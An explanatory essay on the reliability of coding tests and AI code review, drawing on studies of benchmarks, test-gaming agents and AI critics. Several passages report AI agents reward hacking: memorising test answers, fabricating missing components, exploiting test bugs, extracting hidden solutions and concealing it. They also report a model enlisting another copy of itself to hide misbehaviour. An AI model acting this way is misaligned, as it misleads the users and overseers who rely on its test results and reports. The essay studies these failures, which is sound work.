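Tests can also reject correct code. In July 2026, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks. The best models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

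Some tests were too weak, so an incomplete solution could pass. Engineers found this problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and a separate review using AI agents found it in 4.1%. Other tests required details that were not in the request and therefore failed good solutions. A reviewer who trusts such a test will reject correct code, and an assistant that keeps working until the test passes may make that code worse.

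### Agents that work towards the tests

Coding agents often find and fix real mistakes by running a project's tests, reading the results and trying again. This also changes what a pass means, because the agent submits only the version that passed.

Suppose a task is too hard for an agent, so everything it writes is wrong, but each attempt still has a 17% chance of passing the tests. This is the chance that 34 random tests miss a bug that appears on 5% of inputs. If the agent makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.83^10, or about 85%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent learns from each failure. It may learn what is wrong with the program, or only what the tests check.

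*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between agents' results on tests they could see and tests they could not. It gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents saw a written specification and tests that checked each feature separately. The hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check table joins and grouping separately, while a hidden test would check both at once. The specification already required such combinations, and a reference program passed every test in both sets.

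Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably narrow the gap, and in some settings the largest gaps grew.

The gap between visible and hidden test pass rates tended to be wider for larger programs. Among tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 percentage points. Among those with more than 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Features can interact in many more ways in larger programs, but the number of visible tests stayed about the same. Reviewers are also least able to read these programs in full. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation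 in the gap, however.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent satisfied the measure of success without doing what the user wanted. They apply the term too broadly, because an agent that honestly tries to build a database but fails to make its parts work together will also pass the separate tests and fail the combined ones. But some cases are almost certainly reward hacking. For example, one agent was supposed to write a compiler, which translates programs into a form a computer can run, but it produced 2,900 lines that looked up the test inputs in a table of memorised answers.

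*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, in which the tests contradict the written specification. An agent that follows the specification must fail, so a pass indicates cheating. In the paper's own experiments with agents that set up existing software, some tests passed only because the agent had made a replacement for a missing component. Telling agents not to do this reduced the behaviour but didn't prevent it. A reviewer who saw the passing tests would have had no reason to suspect that the real component was missing.

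*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every leading model it tested, across different companies, exploited flaws in how a task was specified. Grok 4 did so most often and Claude models least. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason substantially raised the rate. This fits Wen and colleagues' result, in which a weak reward taught a model to satisfy the check, but the rate may also have risen because better reasoning makes flaws easier to find.

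More capable models haven't always cheated less on tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model on METR's software tasks. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. METR also estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated the cheating, and it considered none of the figures reliable.

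Models can game a benchmark without tampering with its tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. The copied code may have been correct. If so, the passing tests misled people about the models' ability but not about the code, and a reviewer deciding whether to merge it would have had little reason to object.

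In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warns that if later models seem to cheat far less, they may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Outsiders who see only the finished code and its test results can't tell whether a model has stopped gaming tests or become better at hiding it. METR says checking would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

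## Does a review by another AI model help?

Tests miss faults that nobody thought to test for, so some projects have a second AI model review the code. The model's critique lists possible faults, whereas most explanations give reasons to believe the code is correct. For example, a critique of the letter-pair function might include the objection that the code never compares two pairs alphabetically, and a reviewer could confirm this by looking for the comparison in the code.

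A critique can also miss the real fault or invent one. The reviewer then has to judge the critique as well as the code.

### A model trained to find bugs

The best-known experiment is reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), in which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques. To get code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs from being too easy, the contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and those who had inserted a bug could easily tell which critiques had caught it. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT.

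The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per critique. Other contractors rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. For inserted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs. For bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time. Those bugs were easier for people, since a contractor had already caught each one.

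Some contractors wrote critiques by editing CriticGPT's comments. Raters preferred these critiques to those of unaided people 60% of the time, but they were no more popular than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented faults than CriticGPT's, though people working alone invented fewer still. Contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any. McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT's rate of invented faults and petty complaints as "still quite high". Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false claims.

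In one example, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT's code for the "/safedir" task from Perry and colleagues' experiment. The code worked out the full path, then checked only that it began with "/safedir". CriticGPT flagged that a directory with a similar name would pass, which a reviewer can confirm by requesting a file in "/safedir2". It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the task didn't require anything more.

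Another critique covered an encryption program written by a participant in Perry and colleagues' study. CriticGPT correctly flagged that the program ignored the tag that reveals tampering, and it also flagged how the program imported its encryption library. According to the researchers, at least one of its comments on this program was invented. A reviewer who knows little about cryptography would struggle to tell which comments were real.

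### Did the critiques lead to better verdicts?

Every program in these comparisons had a known bug, so the results can't show how often CriticGPT would have objected to correct code. The comparisons also measured the quality of critiques, rather than reviewers' decisions about whether to approve a program.

McAleese and colleagues tested such decisions in a smaller experiment. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem and had 20 minutes to say which one was correct, without running either. Critiques of both solutions didn't significantly improve their choices. The critic was an early version, and the researchers suspect that it had too little computing power for the task, since it had only one attempt at finding the fault in a wrong solution, while they had generated many solutions to get a correct one.

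The researchers also had the critic examine ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had already rated flawless. When it claimed to find a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who saw no critique gave such answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The critic probably found problems that people had missed, but the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Some contractors may also have believed faults that the critic invented. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a summary of the research, acknowledges that people sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented faults.

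### Reviewers who start from an AI review

A reviewer who receives a list of faults may stop looking for others. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested this with 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals, in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). The developers reviewed small Java or Python programs in which the researchers had planted 48 problems. Most were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code, and the rest were functional bugs.

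Each developer was supposed to review one program unaided, one with a review by GPT-4, and one with a review that correctly described every planted problem. The researchers wrote this last review themselves but presented it as AI-generated. They analysed 24 developer reviews from each of the three conditions.

| | Unaided | With GPT-4's review | With a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
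| Planted problems reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time (minutes) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Average confidence (out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the problems GPT-4 reported, which made their reviews longer but no better at covering the planted problems. Two outside developers rated GPT-4's additional findings less severe than the planted problems. GPT-4 also missed some serious bugs. One was a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of base 16, so it would have turned 10 into "12" instead of "A".

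GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who were given these reviews added little, and their final reviews covered only about 50%. Developers working alone found half of the problems. If those with GPT-4's reviews had found half of the problems it missed, their final reviews would have covered about 71%. Perhaps they relied on its review, or perhaps the problems it missed were also harder for people.

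Tufano and colleagues conclude that developers focused on the places GPT-4 had marked. The smaller number of different lines they commented on is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Everyone who reviewed a program with GPT-4's help started from the same comments and kept most of them, so their comments would have overlapped even if they had read the whole program carefully. They also added few new findings, which is better evidence, but the researchers didn't track where people looked.

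The experiment was also small. The researchers estimated that GPT-4's review made no difference to the odds of reporting a planted problem, but within the margin of error, it could have about halved or doubled those odds. The differences in time and confidence weren't statistically significant either. Still, even a complete and correct review didn't appear to save time, probably because developers had to read each comment and check it against the code.

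Tufano and colleagues recommend reading the code before the AI's review, which would let reviewers look for problems independently. They didn't test this approach. However, they also cite an earlier experiment with 85 people in which existing comments helped reviewers find particular kinds of bugs that they would otherwise have overlooked.

### Agreement with advice that was always right

Some AI reviewers also recommend whether to accept a change. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, studied how explaining that recommendation affects people. Their 34 participants, about half of them developers, each judged nine real pull requests to a collection of Python algorithms. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each one.

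For three of the pull requests, participants saw only the recommendation. For another three, they also saw review comments explaining it. For the last three, they saw the comments and could hover over highlighted code to read how that code had influenced the recommendation.

Trust was highest with full explanations (3.99 out of 5), followed by comments alone (3.77) and no explanation (3.41). But participants followed the recommendation most often when they saw only the comments (89%), compared with 77% with full explanations and 67% with no explanation. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two of these differences were statistically significant: trust was higher with full explanations than with no explanation, and participants followed the recommendation more often with comments alone than with no explanation.

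Gao and colleagues suggest that the detailed explanations gave people more to question. Every participant comment that disagreed with the AI's reasoning or expressed uncertainty about it came from the condition with full explanations. One participant found the argument plausible but thought it contradicted the recommendation to reject the change, and accepted the change.

That kind of scrutiny sounds valuable, but in this experiment it could only lead to mistakes. GPT-4o's recommendation always matched the project's actual decision, so anyone who disagreed with it was wrong by the researchers' standard. The study therefore can't show whether explanations help people resist wrong recommendations. To find out, the researchers propose an experiment with two kinds of recommendation and three levels of explanation:

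| Recommendation | No explanation | Comments | Comments and detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67% agreed | 89% agreed | 77% agreed |
| Flawed | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The missing row could change the meaning of the first row. If people followed 40% of flawed recommendations without an explanation and 71% with comments, their ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) would be about 0.7 in both cases, and the comments would only have made them more likely to follow any recommendation. If they followed 40% in both cases, the comments would have considerably improved their ability to tell the difference.

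The experiment has two further weaknesses. A shuffling error made some pull requests appear more often with one kind of explanation than another, so differences between the pull requests could have affected the results. Also, a project's decision to merge a change doesn't reliably show whether the code is correct. More than half of the reasons participants gave for their decisions concerned maintainability.

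### Models that reject correct code

AI reviewers can reject correct code as well as accept incorrect code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. The models had to judge whether each solution met the task description without running it. The researchers asked for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict followed by an explanation and a repair if the model rejected the code.

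The table gives results for three of the models on HumanEval, the set of problems that Kaufman and Murali also used.

| | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: correct code rejected | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o: buggy code accepted | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet: correct code rejected | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet: buggy code accepted | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
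| Gemini 2.0 Flash: correct code rejected | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: buggy code accepted | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |

Asking for a repair made all three models reject both correct and buggy code more often. The models may have taken the request as a sign that something needed repairing, since the prompt asked for extra work only after a rejection. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects. With that prompt, Mistral Small 3.1, one of the three, accepted 14.6% of buggy programs instead of 6.7%.

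These false rejections would create a lot of extra work for a team whose code is mostly correct. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are wrong. At its measured rates, GPT-4o would reject about 21 correct programs and nearly all 20 wrong ones if asked only for a verdict, so about half of its rejections would be mistaken. If it were also asked for an explanation and a repair, three quarters would be mistaken. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

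When the models rejected correct code, 48% of their explanations were claims of a logic error, often without an input that would demonstrate it. Another 14% added a requirement that wasn't in the description. A reviewer can check an added requirement by rereading the description, but has to work through the program to refute a vague claim that its logic is wrong.

Even when a model correctly rejected code, it could misdiagnose the bug. With the longest prompt, the models' explanations nearly always described what would go wrong, but matched the researchers' label for the type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the set of problems. These rates probably exaggerate how misleading the explanations were. In one example, a loop that counted digits stopped at 12 instead of 0. The model identified the faulty condition and explained that the loop should continue to 0, but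 this counted as a mismatch because the model called the fault missing logic instead of a wrong value.

Jin and Chen also used the proposed repair to check each rejection. Their program ran the original code and the repaired version on the same tests, and overturned the rejection if the original passed and the repair either made no difference or broke something. On HumanEval, this reduced the average share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%, though for most of the models a slightly larger share of buggy programs got through. Part of the improvement was to be expected, because the tests included those supplied with the benchmark, which every correct solution should pass. A reviewer with tests that good would have less need for an AI reviewer.

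### AI reviewers in real projects

Newer AI reviewers can search a whole project and run its code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe one that OpenAI uses on all its own pull requests and sells as part of Codex, its coding agent. They write that CriticGPT was unsuitable for practical use. When they gave GPT-5 access to the project and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

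Code authors at OpenAI made changes after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex. The company also reports that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, which would be better evidence of a benefit, but it gives no figures.

Independent researchers have found that developers act on AI comments less often than OpenAI reports for its reviewer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that projects adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier work in which about 60–70% of AI comments remained unresolved. The tools, projects and definitions differ, so these figures don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than the others.

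None of these rates measures how many comments were correct. An author may ignore a comment about a real bug, or change working code to satisfy the reviewer. Adopted AI suggestions were also associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than human suggestions were. That could make later reviews harder, since Singh and colleagues found that people accept more incorrect revisions when code is complex.

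Duma and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 22,000 AI review comments in which those with concrete code suggestions were significantly more likely to lead to changes. Specific suggestions may be easier to check, but developers can also more easily paste them in without checking.

### Something to check, or another opinion

A critique, like an explanation, is most useful when a reviewer can check it with little effort. A model could write "Tie handling may be incorrect in some cases" about a correct function as easily as about a faulty one. A comment that includes an input and the wrong output is more useful because the reviewer can run the function to check it.

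Trębacz and colleagues offer a formula for the value of a comment, which in simpler notation is

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F,

where P is the chance that the comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of verifying it, and F is the further cost of a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour and a false alarm wastes 10 minutes beyond the time spent verifying it. If verification takes 5 minutes, the comment is worth reading as long as it has at least a 21% chance of being correct. If verification takes 30 minutes, that chance must be at least 57%. An unreliable critic can therefore still be useful if its claims are easy to test.

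A bare verdict or a review that finds no problems gives the human reviewer no specific claim to test. The value of a clean review depends on how often the model misses bugs in similar code, which the human reviewer seldom knows. OpenAI deliberately lets its AI reviewer miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

A second opinion is also less useful if both models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two AI reviewers misses 30% of bugs. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9%, but if they miss the same bugs, both will miss 30%. This matters especially when one model writes the code and then reviews it, as Codex does. OpenAI's researchers say Codex's reviewer is about as effective on Codex's code as on human code, but acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this. *AI-to-AI Code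 Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes a suitable experiment, which is to plant known bugs in realistic pull requests and compare reviews by the same model, a related model and an independent one.
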